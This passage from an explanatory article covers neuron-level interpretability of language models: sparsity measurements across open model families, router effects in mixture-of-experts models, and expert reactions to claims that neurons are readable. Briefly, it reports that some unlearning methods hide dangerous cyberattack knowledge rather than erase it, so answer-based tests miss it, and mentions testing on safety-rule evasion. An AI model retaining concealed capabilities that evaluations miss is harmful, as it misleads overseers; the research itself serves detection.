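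Using the same approach, Shone and Dunlap found a problem with "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide knowledge about cyberattacks instead of erasing it. Reading the neurons revealed this, but a test of the model's answers could miss it.

### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. A group that posts its research as Inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token.

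Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons for every token. In each of the four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The table shows the same trend in the other families.

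| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the labels of 286,000 neurons for a single token would take a person 79 hours at one label per second. A path through a balanced decision tree with a million leaves has about 20 tests, which a person could read in a minute or two, but the prediction it explains would be much less accurate.

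Keeping the neurons with the strongest activations takes 286,000 of them to preserve the model's predictions in general, but explaining a particular behaviour can take far fewer, as in the circuits that Arora and colleagues studied. A different way of choosing neurons might also reduce the number. Still, the trend is evidence against the hope that neurons alone will make the largest models easy to understand.

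Inneratom-ai also questioned how far the Goodfire result depends on the router. An expert's neurons seem very selective when researchers look only at the tokens the router sends to that expert. If the expert receives mostly numbers, its neurons will respond mostly to numbers even if they aren't especially suited to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with a simple clustering program made neurons look almost as selective as grouping them with the router did.

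The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the router's choice depends much less on the token. It did recalculate that model's sparsity with the shared expert included, and found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss. Neither calculation tests whether 90 per cent of poles have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to check in a separate labelling study.

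### Knowing the parts and knowing the model

Some researchers saw Cammarata's essay as a historic advance. Others told MIT Technology Review that it changed little, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far.

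Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center went further, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because a researcher could give most neurons a sensible label and still explain almost nothing about what the model does with them.

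The counting network shows how this can happen. Its output is h1 − 2h2, where h1 counts how many of the words "good" and "not" occur and h2 is active only when both do. If we change the 2 to a 1, both neurons keep their names and their activations, but the output for "not good" changes from 0 to 1, so the network now classifies it as favourable. Someone who knew only the names could not tell the two versions apart.

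Checking the weights of two neurons takes a moment, but 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion possible pairs, and some effects depend on more than two neurons at once. Many of these connections may be too weak to matter, but the labels don't show which ones. The original argument against networks was that a neuron has no name and that what it means for the answer depends on other neurons. The studies of 2025 and 2026 seriously weaken the first complaint, but the second still applies.

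Tigges and colleagues examined connections, since they defined a neuron's modes by the circuits around it. They also worked through two cases in which a model separates the different meanings of one neuron. They explained a neuron's role in particular cases, but a complete account of a model would also have to explain how these roles combine across all the texts the model might receive.

*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata agrees some readers have taken his claims too far, and that he considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva look for the basic units in such combinations. On that approach, a single neuron may be readable but too small a unit to explain much.

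Better labels might not fully explain a model, even if they covered every neuron. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, questions the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. The essay discusses features in general, but the same doubt applies to a catalogue of neurons, because listing every part researchers have found doesn't show that the computation consists only of those parts.

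Another objection concerns the texts that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but argued that a good theory should predict behaviour in new situations, and proposed tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get around safety rules. Ameisen and colleagues had already met this difficulty when they could not trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request in scrambled spelling.

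The post also suggests testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. By that standard, a label such as "Colorado" adds little when the prompt already mentions Colorado. The neurons that revealed knowledge remaining after unlearning pass the test more easily, because neither the prompt nor the model's answer showed that knowledge.
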